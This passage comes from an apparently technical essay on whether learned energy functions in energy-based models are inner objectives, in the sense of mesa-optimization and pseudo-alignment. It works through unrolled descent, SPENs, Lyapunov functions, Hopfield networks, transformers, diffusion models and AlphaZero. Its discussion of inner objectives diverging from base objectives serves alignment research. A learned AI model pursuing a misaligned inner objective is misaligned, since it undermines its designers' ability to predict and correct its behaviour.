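A skeptic could say that these examples need no talk of objectives, and that "pseudo-alignment" is another name for a familiar statistical problem. A feedforward network that computes 2x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) makes the same mistake at x = 3, and most people would say that it generalized badly. Three points do not determine a curve, and a fourth example at x = 3 would rule out B. LeCun and colleagues rely on standard learning theory to connect the training loss to the loss on new examples. Those results assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so they give no guarantee about inputs outside that range, whether or not the system uses an energy.

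The argument for a separate concept is that a search changes the effect of an error. Suppose an energy is accurate for 999 candidates out of 1,000 and far too low for one bad candidate. Its average error is small, and checking a few candidates at random would probably miss the problem. But a thorough search will return the bad candidate, because it looks for the lowest energy. Gygli and colleagues addressed this by searching during training for the candidates that their network scored most inaccurately. They got the best results by training on these together with candidates from the ordinary search.

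An ordinary feedforward network does not compare candidates, so it has no search that could find such errors or that someone could strengthen after training. An energy-based model has one, and strengthening it can fix a search failure but make an objective failure worse.

The skeptic is right about A and B. Neither needs a search, because a formula gives its minimum directly. The distinction is useful when no such formula is available and the strength of the search can change. Generalization error normally describes the errors a fixed system makes on new inputs. In the translation experiment, the model and the test sentences stayed the same, and a better search alone reduced the score from 30.3 to 2.1.

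## Can the energy be only a way of writing a feedforward network?

On the parameterization reading, a system that runs ten descent steps on a learned energy is a ten-layer network, and the energy is a compact way to specify what the layers compute. The network therefore has no more of an objective than an ordinary image classifier does. If the energy is lowest at a wrong answer, that is a property of a formula inside the network, and it matters only if it affects the output.

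The argument for this reading is based on a mathematical equivalence between descent steps and layers, which holds for every system of this kind, and a fact about unrolled training, which applies only to some.

### Descent steps as layers

Many modern networks are residual networks, in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

y_next = y + g(x, y)

Here g is the correction, a function with learned weights. The descent rule has the same form, with g(x, y) = −a · dE/dy. One descent step is therefore one residual layer, which takes in a candidate and outputs a corrected version. Ten steps are ten such layers in a row, all with the same weights because every step uses the same energy. The first layer receives the starting candidate, and the last layer returns the answer.

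Take the energy E = (y − wx)² / 2 again, this time with a step size of 0.1. Its slope is y − wx, so each layer computes

y_next = 0.9y + 0.1wx

If the search starts at 0, the first layer returns 0.1wx, the second 0.19wx, the third 0.271wx and the tenth about 0.651wx. Together, the ten layers multiply x by a constant, so a programmer could replace the search with one multiplication without changing the output.

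The equivalence is uncontroversial. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* describes unrolled descent as "API-equivalent to a feed-forward network", meaning that other software can call it and train it like an ordinary network. Engineers also use the equivalence to design networks, a practice called algorithm unrolling. They cut off a classical iterative algorithm after a few steps and turn some of its constants into trainable weights. *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that running the resulting network amounts to running the algorithm for that many steps. The designer decides whether the layers share their weights.

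In *Learned iterative networks*, Hauptmann and Öktem (2025) survey this approach in image reconstruction, which recovers an image from indirect measurements such as those from a CT scan. They treat the iterative algorithm as a blueprint for the set of functions that training can choose from. The algorithm fixes how the network computes, and the training problem separately determines what it computes. This is close to the parameterization reading, and it comes from a field outside the debate about inner objectives.

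Using an energy restricts the layers, because the corrections have to be the slopes of a single function. For example, an ordinary residual layer can move candidates around in a circle, but a layer derived from an energy can't, because a candidate that keeps going downhill never returns to where it started. On the parameterization reading, this restriction is only a design choice, like building an image network to treat every part of the picture the same way.

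But the equivalence proves little on its own, because it holds for any search that stops after a fixed number of steps. A chess program that looks exactly four moves ahead also performs a fixed computation, which someone with enough patience could write out as layers. It still searches, and its scoring rule is still the criterion by which it chooses moves. The equivalence also works in reverse. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) points out that an ordinary network can be interpreted as an iterative algorithm with different parameters at each step. (Whether an energy found afterwards in an ordinary network could be its objective is a separate question.)

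If being equivalent to a feedforward network ruled out having an objective, no program with a step limit could have one. Anyone who thinks the energy is only a parameterization therefore needs another reason to think that the descent isn't really a search for low energy, and unrolled training provides one.

### What unrolled training rewards

In its basic form, unrolled training scores only the last candidate. After ten steps, that candidate is

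y_10 = y_0 − a · (sum of the slopes at y_0, y_1, ..., y_9)

The loss is zero whenever the slopes along the path add up to the right total. Suppose x = 1, the correct answer is 2, the search starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The ten slopes must then add up to −20, and any ten numbers with that sum give zero loss. The program stops before computing the slope at y_10, so that slope is not part of the sum. It would be zero if y_10 were a minimum, but nothing in the loss requires this.

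With the energy (y − wx)² / 2, training can produce the correct output only by adjusting w. The ten steps end at 0.651wx, so w has to be about 3.07 for the system to return 2x. Every output is then correct, but the minimum of the energy is at 3.07x. At x = 1, the search stops at 2, where the slope is still −1.07, and another ten steps would take the candidate to about 2.70.

A more flexible network could learn energies of other shapes. The table compares this energy with two others that also have zero training loss, using the input x = 1.

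| Number of steps | (y − 3.07x)² / 2 | −2xy | 5(y − 2x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 (used in training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 20 | 2 |
| Minimum of the energy | 3.07 | none | 2 |

At x = 1, the energy −2xy slopes downward at the same rate everywhere, so each step adds 0.2 to the candidate and the search would never settle. The energy has no lowest point, so it doesn't single out any answer as best. Yet a system with this energy returns 2x for every input, provided it stops after exactly ten steps. With 5(y − 2x)², the first step lands on the correct answer and the later steps leave it there. People usually imagine this second kind of energy when they hear that a system finds the lowest-energy answer, but it doesn't achieve a lower training loss than −2xy.

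The best argument for the parameterization reading is that the number 3.07 depends on the step size and the number of steps, which programmers may have picked to save computing time. With four steps of size 0.5, as in the earlier example, training would have set w to about 2.13. The two trained systems give the same output for every input, but if the minimum of the energy were the objective, they would have different objectives solely because their step sizes and numbers of steps differ.

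The deletion test that separated energy functions from reward models does not help here, because it can show that a function contributes to the output but not that the function is an objective. Deleting the energy would break the system, but so would deleting the weights of any layer in any network.

A defender of the goal reading could answer that the system aims at 3.07x and runs out of time, since the energy falls at every step and the definition of an optimizer doesn't require the search to find the best option. The defender could also cite Hubinger and colleagues' notion of suboptimality alignment, but their cleaning robot has an objective that we can describe without mentioning the defect in its optimization. In the ten-step system, training set the minimum too far away by exactly the amount needed to make up for stopping early. The answer fails completely for −2xy, which has no minimum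 for the search to fall short of.

### Structured prediction energy networks

This problem first became important with structured prediction energy networks (SPENs), which David Belanger and Andrew McCallum introduced in 2016. SPENs predict outputs with many parts that depend on each other, such as the pixels of an image. A deep network computes one energy for the whole output, and gradient descent adjusts all the parts together.

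The training method for the first SPENs searched for wrong answers whose energy was too low compared with the correct answer's, then changed the network to fix this. When the search missed such answers, the network received no training signal. In 2017 Belanger, Bishan Yang and McCallum avoided this problem by switching to unrolled training in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*.

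One of their tasks was to remove noise from depth images taken with a Kinect sensor. They trained on crops from 200 images of one scene and tested on 5,500 images of other scenes. Their best system reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4, where higher is better. An earlier method that unrolled a more sophisticated optimizer on a simpler energy reached 36.3.

They also found that systems trained with 3 descent steps worked better than systems trained with 20, both for a simple energy and for a deep network. One explanation they suggest is that a shallow unrolled network is easier to train. This explanation treats the steps as layers. They acknowledge that descent hasn't converged after so few steps, so "we lose the contract" that the system is minimizing its energy, but they consider this acceptable if the predictions are accurate. For their methods of making descent fast, they found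 it important to use the same number of steps in training and testing.

Some of these systems were even closer to ordinary networks than the worked example is. Training could set a separate step size for each step, so the layers were no longer identical, and a feedforward network could supply the first candidate.

But other results suggest that the energy helped. An ordinary feedforward network with a similar architecture scored only 37.0 on the denoising task. This is consistent with the parameterization reading, since some ways of writing a network may be better than others. An energy might make good layers easier to find.

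The second task, semantic role labeling, is harder to dismiss. The system had to work out who did what in a sentence, for example that "I" is the buyer in "I want to buy a car". Some combinations of labels are forbidden, such as giving two overlapping phrases roles for the same verb. Belanger and colleagues added terms to the energy that penalize these combinations.

Their best SPEN, which used ten steps, scored 80.7 on a test set of newspaper text, and a baseline that scored each label separately got 80.0. On text from a different source, the SPEN did slightly worse than the baseline, 69.4 against 69.9, probably because it had overfitted. Both systems then needed a final stage to enforce the rules. For the baseline, a sophisticated solver did better than simple heuristics, but for the SPEN the solver and the heuristics gave identical scores. Belanger and colleagues concluded that the learned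 energy was already leading the descent toward answers that obeyed the rules.

A programmer can add a rule to the energy as a penalty and get outputs that mostly follow it. That is easier to explain if the energy carries some information about which answers are good. The evidence is limited, though, because training adjusted the strength of each penalty along with everything else.

### Three experiments on one curve

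A SPEN's output can have thousands of dimensions, which makes it impossible to plot the whole energy and see where its minima are. Amos and Yarats (2020) used a much smaller problem in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*. The input was a number x between 0 and 2π, and the correct output was x sin(x). With one input and one output, they could plot the energy of every pair as a contour map.

Amos and Yarats trained two energy functions with the same squared-error loss. They trained one with unrolled gradient descent, using ten steps of size 0.1 from a start at 0. They trained the other with a sampling method that chooses its next candidates without using slopes, which they had modified so that they could backpropagate through it. In each of ten rounds, this method draws 100 candidates from a bell curve, gives most weight to the ten or so with the lowest energies, and moves and resizes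 the curve to fit them. The answer is the center of the final curve.

The two systems reached the same training loss with very different energies. The energy trained with sampling had local minima around the correct curve. The energy trained with gradient descent led candidates from 0 to the right answer in ten steps but had no minimum there, and Amos and Yarats comment that there is no reason it should have one. When they changed the number of steps after training, the gradient descent system's predictions quickly became unreasonable.

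The difference comes from the information each search uses. Gradient descent uses only the slopes at the candidates it visits, and training can make these slopes add up to the right total. The sampling method compares energies across a range of candidates, so its bell curve settles on the correct answer only if the energies around that answer are low.

Both searches run for a fixed number of rounds, and both are equivalent to feedforward networks, but only one produced an energy whose minima were in the right places. Equivalence to a feedforward network therefore doesn't determine whether an energy's minimum is meaningful.

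In *NOVAS*, Ioannis Exarchos and colleagues used code that Amos had shared to repeat the comparison, and added a sampling method of their own. Unrolled gradient descent gave the same result as before. They write that the network learned to compensate for the "faulty" inner loop, and that the result "resembles more ordinary regression than energy-based structured prediction", which is essentially the parameterization reading. Changing the number of steps after training again made the gradient descent system much less accurate, while both sampling methods kept working.

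One version of their method sent the training signal through only the last round of sampling, so the signal carried no information about how to shape the earlier part of the path. The energy still had its minima along the true curve.

Sodhi and colleagues used the same curve to study how the starting point affects the energy. They tried unrolled gradient descent and unrolled Gauss-Newton, which approximates the energy by a parabola at each step and jumps to its lowest point. Starting from 0, both methods reached a low loss but produced an energy with several minima, some of them away from the correct answers. They explain that the energy "need only be good enough for the optimizer" to get from 0 to the right answer in a fixed number of steps.

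They then started every training search at the correct answer. The loss was low again, but the energies were different from before because they only had to keep the candidate where it was. A flat energy would do this perfectly, but it would be useless once the system had to find an answer it didn't already have.

For comparison, Sodhi and colleagues trained an energy with LEO, their version of maximum likelihood training. LEO compares the correct answers with candidates sampled near the current energy's minimum, and does not backpropagate through the search. It produced nearly the same energy from both starting points, with a single valley around the correct curve.

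These experiments are early and very small. All three use the same curve, and the second relied on code from the first, so they are better seen as one result that several groups examined than as three independent findings. They show that unrolled training can produce an energy with misplaced minima even when the outputs are accurate, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

### Is this a fault of one training method?

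The obvious reply is that these experiments reveal a flaw in one way of training energies, and that other ways avoid it. Amos and Yarats partly make this reply. They say they wanted to show what happens with plain unrolled descent, and mention random step counts and multiple starting points as possible remedies.

Random step counts would help because the loss can then be zero only if the energy's slope is zero at the correct answer. Suppose training sometimes stops after ten steps and sometimes after eleven, and the loss is zero in both cases. The tenth and eleventh candidates must then both be the correct answer, so the eleventh step did not move the candidate. A step leaves the candidate in place only where the slope is zero. Of the three energies in the table, only 5(y − 2x)² has zero slope at the correct answer. After eleven steps, (y − 3.07x)² / 2 gives 2.11 and −2xy gives 2.2.

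A zero slope could also mean the top of a hill. Searching from many different starting points helps distinguish a hilltop from the bottom of a valley, where the searches can all end. Small descent steps move candidates near a hilltop away from it, so the searches will not normally all end there.

The remedies work less well if the network is too simple to satisfy every condition at once. With the energy (y − wx)² / 2 and only w to adjust, training on an equal mix of 10-step and 20-step searches gives w ≈ 2.56. The minimum moves closer to the correct answer, but the outputs, 1.67x after 10 steps and 2.25x after 20, get worse.

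Several other changes have a similar effect:

- Some of the SPENs had a loss on every candidate along the path, with more weight on later ones. Belanger and colleagues did this to make descent faster and to help the training signal reach the early steps. But if such a loss reached zero, consecutive candidates would all have to be correct, so the slope there would again be zero.
- Training can set the slopes directly. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024) describes backpropagation through the descent steps as slow and unstable, and instead supervises the gradients of a sequence of energies. The loss then no longer depends only on where a descent ends.
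- Programmers can use a search that compares energies over a wider area, such as the sampling methods above. Amos and Yarats warn that these can also overfit to their settings, in less obvious ways.

Such remedies are now in use: the 2026 Sudoku model of Chen and colleagues, for example, trained with random step counts and step sizes.

An energy can also depend on the search when training doesn't backpropagate through it. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, found the same problem with a version of maximum likelihood training, which here requires sampling images from the model. Proper sampling would take far too long, so they started from random noise, ran noisy gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 100, and treated the results as if they were proper samples.

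The method produced realistic faces, but the energy did not describe the distribution of real faces. Nijkamp and colleagues call the procedure "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". Training compares real images with the short run's output and stops changing the energy when the two match on average in the features that the network measures. It therefore makes the output correct for a run of that length. A run continued indefinitely would approach a different distribution, possibly far from the real one.

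They responded by adopting something very like the parameterization reading. They treat the short run as a residual network with one layer per step and noise added at each layer, and they keep this network as their model of the images. They discard the distribution that the energy defines, and say that its only purpose was to guide the short run.

The problem therefore does depend on training, as the reply claims, but unrolled training is not the only cause. The risk arises whenever training always uses the same short search and scores the energy by where that search ends. An energy trained this way may work only as part of that search, and its minimum may have no meaning of its own.

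For energies without this problem, the parameterization reading is true but incomplete. A system that takes ten steps of size 0.1 on the energy 5(y − 2x)² is a ten-layer network, just like the others. But it also returns 2x after 20 or 100 steps, from any starting point, and a good sampling search on the same energy would find the same answer. Describing these as different networks doesn't explain why they agree, but the location of the energy's minimum does. In the system with its minimum at 3.07x, the location of the minimum would give the wrong prediction even for the search used in training.

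## When several energies describe the same behaviour, which one is the objective?

An energy is not necessarily a system's objective just because its minimum predicts what the system returns. Mathematicians can find an energy for almost anything that settles down, including things that nobody would credit with an objective. They can usually find many for the same system, and these may rank its states differently.

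### Energies for things that settle

A cup of coffee cools until it reaches room temperature. The difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's falls the whole time, so it looks like an energy that the coffee minimizes.

Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function for a given resting point is lowest there and never rises as the system moves nearby. It is strict if it keeps falling until the system comes to rest. People often call it the system's energy, by analogy with physical systems that lose energy (*Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations*, 2022).

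Lyapunov functions are useful for proving stability. According to the theorem in *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025), a system with a Lyapunov function stays near its resting point if it starts close enough, and also converges to that point if the function is strict.

The reverse is true as well, under mild conditions: a system that reliably returns to a resting point has a strict Lyapunov function. One way to construct it uses only the system's behavior. From each state, let the system run and add up its squared distance from the resting point over the rest of its path. This total falls as the system moves, because less of the path remains. (The total must be finite, which it is if the system approaches the resting point quickly enough.)

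This works for coffee, for a pendulum with friction and for a neural network whose repeated updates converge. A program that always finishes has an even simpler falling quantity, the number of steps left. Finding a quantity that falls is therefore very weak evidence that a system has an objective.

### Hopfield networks

The classic neural network with an energy is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. Its units each have the value 1 or −1, and weighted connections join them. The units update one at a time. Each adds up the weighted values of the others, plus its own constant, and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

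Dai and Du give the condition for an energy to exist: the connection between any two units must have the same weight in both directions. The energy is then

E = −(sum of w_ij · x_i · x_j over all pairs) − (sum of b_i · x_i over all units)

where x_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and b_i is the constant. No update raises this energy, so the network settles. If the weights place stored patterns at the minima, the network works as a memory, because a search that starts from a damaged pattern can end at the complete one.

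Two units are enough to show why the weights must match. If the constants are zero and both weights are 1, each unit copies the other, the energy is −x_1 · x_2, and the network settles once the units agree. If one weight is changed to −1, unit 1 still copies unit 2, but unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1. Starting from (1, 1) and updating unit 2 first, the network goes to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). Because it returns to its starting state, no energy can fall at every step.

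Each unit in the network that settles only adds up its inputs. No unit computes the energy, which is part of the mathematician's analysis.

### What gradient descent requires

In gradient descent on an energy, every update must follow the downhill slope of that one function. This is a stronger condition than some quantity falling with each update. When the candidate has several components, the slope is a list with one entry per component, called the gradient.

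We can test whether an update is the gradient of some function by using its Jacobian, a table of how each component of the update changes with each component of the candidate. If the update is a gradient, the Jacobian is symmetric, because differentiating a smooth function by z1 and then z2 gives the same result as differentiating in the other order. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) explains that the converse also holds on a region without holes. If the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere in such a region, the update is the gradient of some function there.

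When the output is a single number, the Jacobian has one entry, so it is always symmetric. Any smooth update rule for one number is therefore gradient descent on some energy, even if nobody designed it that way.

With two numbers, an update can fail the test. Consider a system that moves according to

dz1/dt = −z1 − z2

dz2/dt = z1 − z2

In the system dz/dt = −Az with A = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], the squared distance from zero, z1² + z2², changes at the rate 2z1(−z1 − z2) + 2z2(z1 − z2), which simplifies to −2(z1² + z2²). This rate is negative everywhere except at zero, so the squared distance is a strict Lyapunov function.

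However, this update is not gradient descent on any energy. Such an energy would need slopes of z1 + z2 in the first direction and −z1 + z2 in the second. The derivative of the first slope with respect to z2 would then have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to z1, but they are 1 and −1.

If the slopes came from an energy function, adding them up along any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give the difference in energy between the two points. But going through (1, 0) gives 0 and going through (0, 1) gives 2, so no energy function has these slopes.

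The system spirals into zero because A has eigenvalues 1 + i and 1 − i, whose imaginary parts produce the rotation. Gradient descent in continuous time cannot spiral this way, because its linear approximation near a resting point has only real eigenvalues. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists this property.

The same system also lowers z1² + 2z2². The point (2, 0) scores 4 on both measures, while (0, 1.5) scores 2.25 on the first and 4.5 on the second. Which point is better therefore depends on the measure, even though the system lowers both measures to zero.

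This is an example of a general result. In *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux proved that, under technical conditions, the motion of any system with a strict Lyapunov function can be written as that function's gradient multiplied by a matrix. The matrix can turn and stretch the gradient, but the motion is always downhill on the function. Each of the two measures above has its own matrix, and multiplying either measure's gradient by its matrix gives the same motion.

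From behaviour alone, we can infer only the combination of an energy and a way of descending it. If we know that the search is plain gradient descent, the updates determine the energy up to a constant. In an energy-based model, we know this because programmers wrote the search. If training had produced the search too, many pairs of energy and search would fit the same behaviour.

An asymmetric Jacobian does not rule out an objective, though. A hiker who spirals up a mountain may still be trying to reach the top, and many good search methods don't take the steepest path.

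### Transformers as energy descent

Several groups have described transformers in terms of energy, mostly focusing on attention, which updates each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Dai and Du connect attention to a modern version of the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and moves its current state toward the most similar ones. One update of that network has the same formula as attention.

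*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attention layer takes one gradient step on an energy if two conditions hold. The token and the transformed versions of the other tokens must all lie on the same sphere. The matrix that determines what information tokens pass on must be a multiple of the one that determines how strongly they attend to each other.

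Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real transformers usually leave the first matrix free, and that each layer has its own weights. Even if every layer were a descent step, each could lower a different energy, and no single quantity would have to fall from the first layer to the last. Their energy is also low when a token is close to the transformed versions of other tokens, and it doesn't measure whether the model predicts the right next word.

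In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) instead built a language model around an energy whose gradient closely resembles a transformer layer. They apply that layer repeatedly with the same weights. Each token has its own energy, which depends on the tokens before it. At every step, the gradient is multiplied by a matrix. If this matrix has a certain restricted form, each token's energy falls once the earlier tokens have settled. In general, though, training can produce a matrix that lets the energy rise.

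Dehmamy and colleagues found that the settings that guarantee gradient descent do not necessarily give the best models. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and they also proved that, without the usual normalization of tokens, only the symmetric part affects whether the energy falls. In the spiral, for example, the symmetric part of A moves the state straight toward zero, and the antisymmetric part rotates it.

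The energy-based model performed about as well as an ordinary transformer layer applied repeatedly. On a large collection of web text, its average test loss was 3.467, compared with 3.454 for the repeated layer, a difference well within the variation between runs. A standard transformer with separate weights for each layer had a lower loss of 2.921, but it was also larger, with 124 million parameters against 90 million. These results give little reason to expect that ordinary training would produce a network that descends a single energy.

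### Do diffusion models need an energy?

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, provide evidence from much larger networks. At each noise level, the network takes a noisy image and outputs a direction to move in, which should be the gradient of the log probability. Most of these networks output the direction without first computing an energy, so their outputs aren't guaranteed to pass the symmetry test as a true gradient would. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) reports small violations.

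Salimans and Ho compared networks that output the score directly with networks that compute an energy and differentiate it (*Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, 2021). The two kinds performed equally well when their structures were comparable. The energy was the squared distance between the noisy image and the network's output, divided by a constant for each noise level. *Memory in Plain Sight* (2023) gives this energy's gradient, which contains the usual diffusion direction and an extra term that makes the whole expression a true gradient.

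Later experiments gave conflicting results. Horvat and Pfister (2024) answered the theoretical question in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*. They proved that a network's output does not have to be a gradient to produce samples from exactly the right distribution. Being a gradient is also not sufficient, because the network can learn the gradient of the wrong function.

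To show that the directions need not come from an energy, they added a rotation to the correct directions for a two-dimensional bell curve. If both variances are 1, their example is exactly −Az. The rotation moves points around circles of constant probability, so the distribution stays the same. Someone who saw only the samples could not tell whether the network's directions came from an energy.

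In *Equilibrium Matching*, Wang and Du (2025) trained an image generator that is even closer to an energy-based model. It uses the same directions at every noise level and generates images by ordinary gradient descent, but the code contains no energy function. They measured how far the learned directions were from being a gradient and found values close to zero. When they changed the network to compute an explicit energy, the image error score rose from 57.5 to between 73 and 76 when they trained from scratch, and to 63.9 when they started from the trained network. They attribute the worse scores to the difficulty of training through second derivatives.

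An explicit energy matters more when something other than the descent depends on it. In simulations of molecules, a network can predict the forces on atoms directly, or it can compute an energy and differentiate it to get the forces. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that predicting forces directly takes two to three times less computation and is sometimes more accurate. But with directly predicted forces, the work done in moving atoms depends on the path they take, and the simulation does not conserve energy. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) found these errors hard to monitor and correct.

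### Stopping early is like adding a penalty

An energy-based model has its energy in the code, so it might seem that there is nothing to infer. Even then, a different energy can describe the outputs better. The ten-step network that returns 2x has the energy (y − 3.07x)² / 2, a starting point of 0 and a step size of 0.1. Its output is also the exact minimum of

(y − 3.07x)² / 2 + 0.535y² / 2

The second term is a penalty for moving away from 0. Each step of the search leaves 90% of the remaining distance, so ten steps cover 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651, of the distance from 0 to 3.07x. Adding a penalty of p · y² / 2 moves the minimum from 3.07x to 3.07x / (1 + p). This new minimum matches the point the search reaches when 1 + p = 1 / 0.651, which gives p ≈ 0.535 for every input.

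More steps correspond to a weaker penalty. With this step size, the penalty would be 1.44 for five steps and 0.138 for twenty. If the search started somewhere other than 0, the penalty would be on distance from that point instead.

For an output with several components, the penalty can differ by direction. If the energy's curvature were five times as large in one direction, ten steps would cover more than 99.9% of the distance, and the matching penalty would be only 0.005. Energies with several minima do not generally have such a simple equivalent.

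The energy with the penalty equals 0.768(y − 2x)² plus a term that doesn't depend on y, so it ranks candidates exactly as squared error would if the correct answer is 2x. The system's inner objective disagrees with its base objective if we identify it by the energy in the code, but agrees perfectly if we identify it by the energy that the system's outputs minimize.

The outputs do not single out the second energy either, because they also minimize |y − 2x| and every other function whose lowest point is at 2x.

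### Bottle caps and livers

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. The example comes from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against defining optimization by a system's effects. Under one such definition, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap would then be optimizing for water staying in the bottle.

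A defender could reply that a bottle cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan therefore gave a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to describe easily. He could not live or earn money without it, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do to make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. He concluded that a definition of an optimizer should refer to the algorithm inside the system.

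One commenter suggested looking at a system's behaviour in a wider range of circumstances. A superintelligent bottle cap would stay on the bottle even if people tried to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in favorable conditions. This distinguishes the two caps, but resistance to disturbance is not enough to show that a system has an objective, since coffee returns to room temperature however many times someone reheats it.

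Examining a system's mechanism does not immediately solve the problem. Filan counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can tell that each iteration improves its objective a little. But the same is true of every system with a strict Lyapunov function, including the coffee. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that relied on a system's mechanism and avoided his counterexamples.

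### Is an explicit representation enough?

Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be "explicitly represented within the system". This rules out the coffee, the bottle cap and the liver. It probably rules out the Hopfield network too, since nothing in that network computes the energy. In the ten-step system, only (y − 3.07x)² / 2 appears in the code, so the requirement favors it over the version with the penalty.

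A program might contain an energy function that it never calls, so being present in the system isn't enough to make an energy function the objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as the objective "actively being used" in the optimization algorithm. By this description, an energy function would have to affect which output the system returns.

Explicitness can also depend on how someone writes the program. The ten-step system's update, y − 0.1(y − 3.07x), contains the slope of an energy, but it simplifies to 0.9y + 0.307x, which looks like an ordinary layer. The simplification doesn't change the outputs, so it would be strange if it removed the system's objective. Wang and Du's image generator raises the same problem, because its code would contain no energy even if its directions were exactly a gradient.

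The causal requirement is therefore more important than explicitness, but it is too weak on its own, since even −2xy, which has no lowest point, can cause a ten-step system to return 2x. For an energy to be an objective, it should affect the output by making the system favor candidates with lower energy. (Establishing that it does so takes experiments on the system, because the outputs alone fit too many energies.)

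Some energy-based models clearly meet this standard, because they run several descents and keep the result with the lowest energy. Suppose the ten-step system does this for x = 1, with one descent starting at 0 and the other at 1. They end at 2 and about 2.35, respectively. The energy in the code is 0.57 for the first result and 0.26 for the second, so the program returns 2.35, which is wrong. An observer who had inferred the energy 0.768(y − 2x)² from the original outputs would have expected the program to keep 2.

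This choice depends on the energy's values, so a network that produced only directions could not make it. A single descent is weaker evidence, because any other energy with the same slopes along the path would lead to the same answer.

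## When is the energy a heuristic for judging candidates?

A program can use a function to choose which candidate to return even when the function is only a proxy for something else. A chess program chooses moves by their scores, but the scores are supposed to indicate who will win, and they serve no purpose once someone has won. On the heuristic reading, a learned energy is the same kind of proxy.

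A heuristic must estimate how well a candidate does by some further standard, and that standard must be able to correct the system in some way. Without the second condition, almost any learned function would qualify, since training nearly always fits a function to something.

### AlphaZero

The best-known pairing of a learned function with a hand-written tree search is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value, v. The probabilities guide where the search looks first, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

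To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a fixed number of simulations, typically 800. Each one has three steps:

1. The search starts at the current position and follows moves through the positions it has already examined. It favors moves with a high average score, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and the network scores it.
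3. It includes that score in the average for every move along the path.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, or picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

AlphaZero's search also uses the rules of the game. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the search stops there and uses the actual result instead of v, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Training also uses the rules to correct the network. AlphaZero plays complete games against itself, the final positions are scored by the rules, and training reduces the squared difference between v and the result.

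Hubinger and colleagues describe this arrangement as a hard-coded search "with learned heuristics", and v meets both conditions. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) similarly treats v as an evaluation function whose estimates the search refines.

Heuristics don't have to be learned. In 2017 the chess program Stockfish used an evaluation function that people had designed and tuned. Its programmers trusted the function only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks were pending, and made the program search further in all others. AlphaZero's learned heuristic made its search much more selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

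### A small game tree

Suppose a program like AlphaZero can capture the opponent's queen (move A) or make a quieter move (move B). The network scores the position after A at 0.8 and the position after B at 0.1. But A is a blunder because it lets the opponent checkmate immediately.

The opponent has two replies to A, recapturing a piece and giving checkmate. The network scores positions from the program's side. It gives the position after the recapture 0.7. It gives the checkmate position 0.6, perhaps because the program still has more pieces.

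The table shows the first four simulations through A, first in a search that has access to the rules and then in one that relies on the network throughout.

| Simulation | Position reached | Score with rules | Average with rules | Score without rules | Average without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After A | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Opponent recaptures | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Checkmate | −1 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
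| 4 | Checkmate or beyond | −1 | −0.13 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

If the program stopped after one simulation for each move, it would play A and lose. With the rules, two visits to the checkmate bring the average for A below zero, even though the network still scores the position after A at 0.8. If the positions after B all score about 0.1, most of the remaining simulations will go to B, and the program will play it.

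Without the rules, the third simulation does not detect that the game is over, and the fourth continues past the checkmate. The average for A stays far above 0.1, so the program plays A. More simulations will not help as long as the network gives high scores to the positions they reach.

A search without rules can still correct some mistakes. If the network had scored the checkmate and the position beyond it at −0.9, the average for A would have fallen to about −0.08, and the program would have chosen B. But the search would then be using one of the network's estimates to correct another, so it would not correct a mistake common to both.

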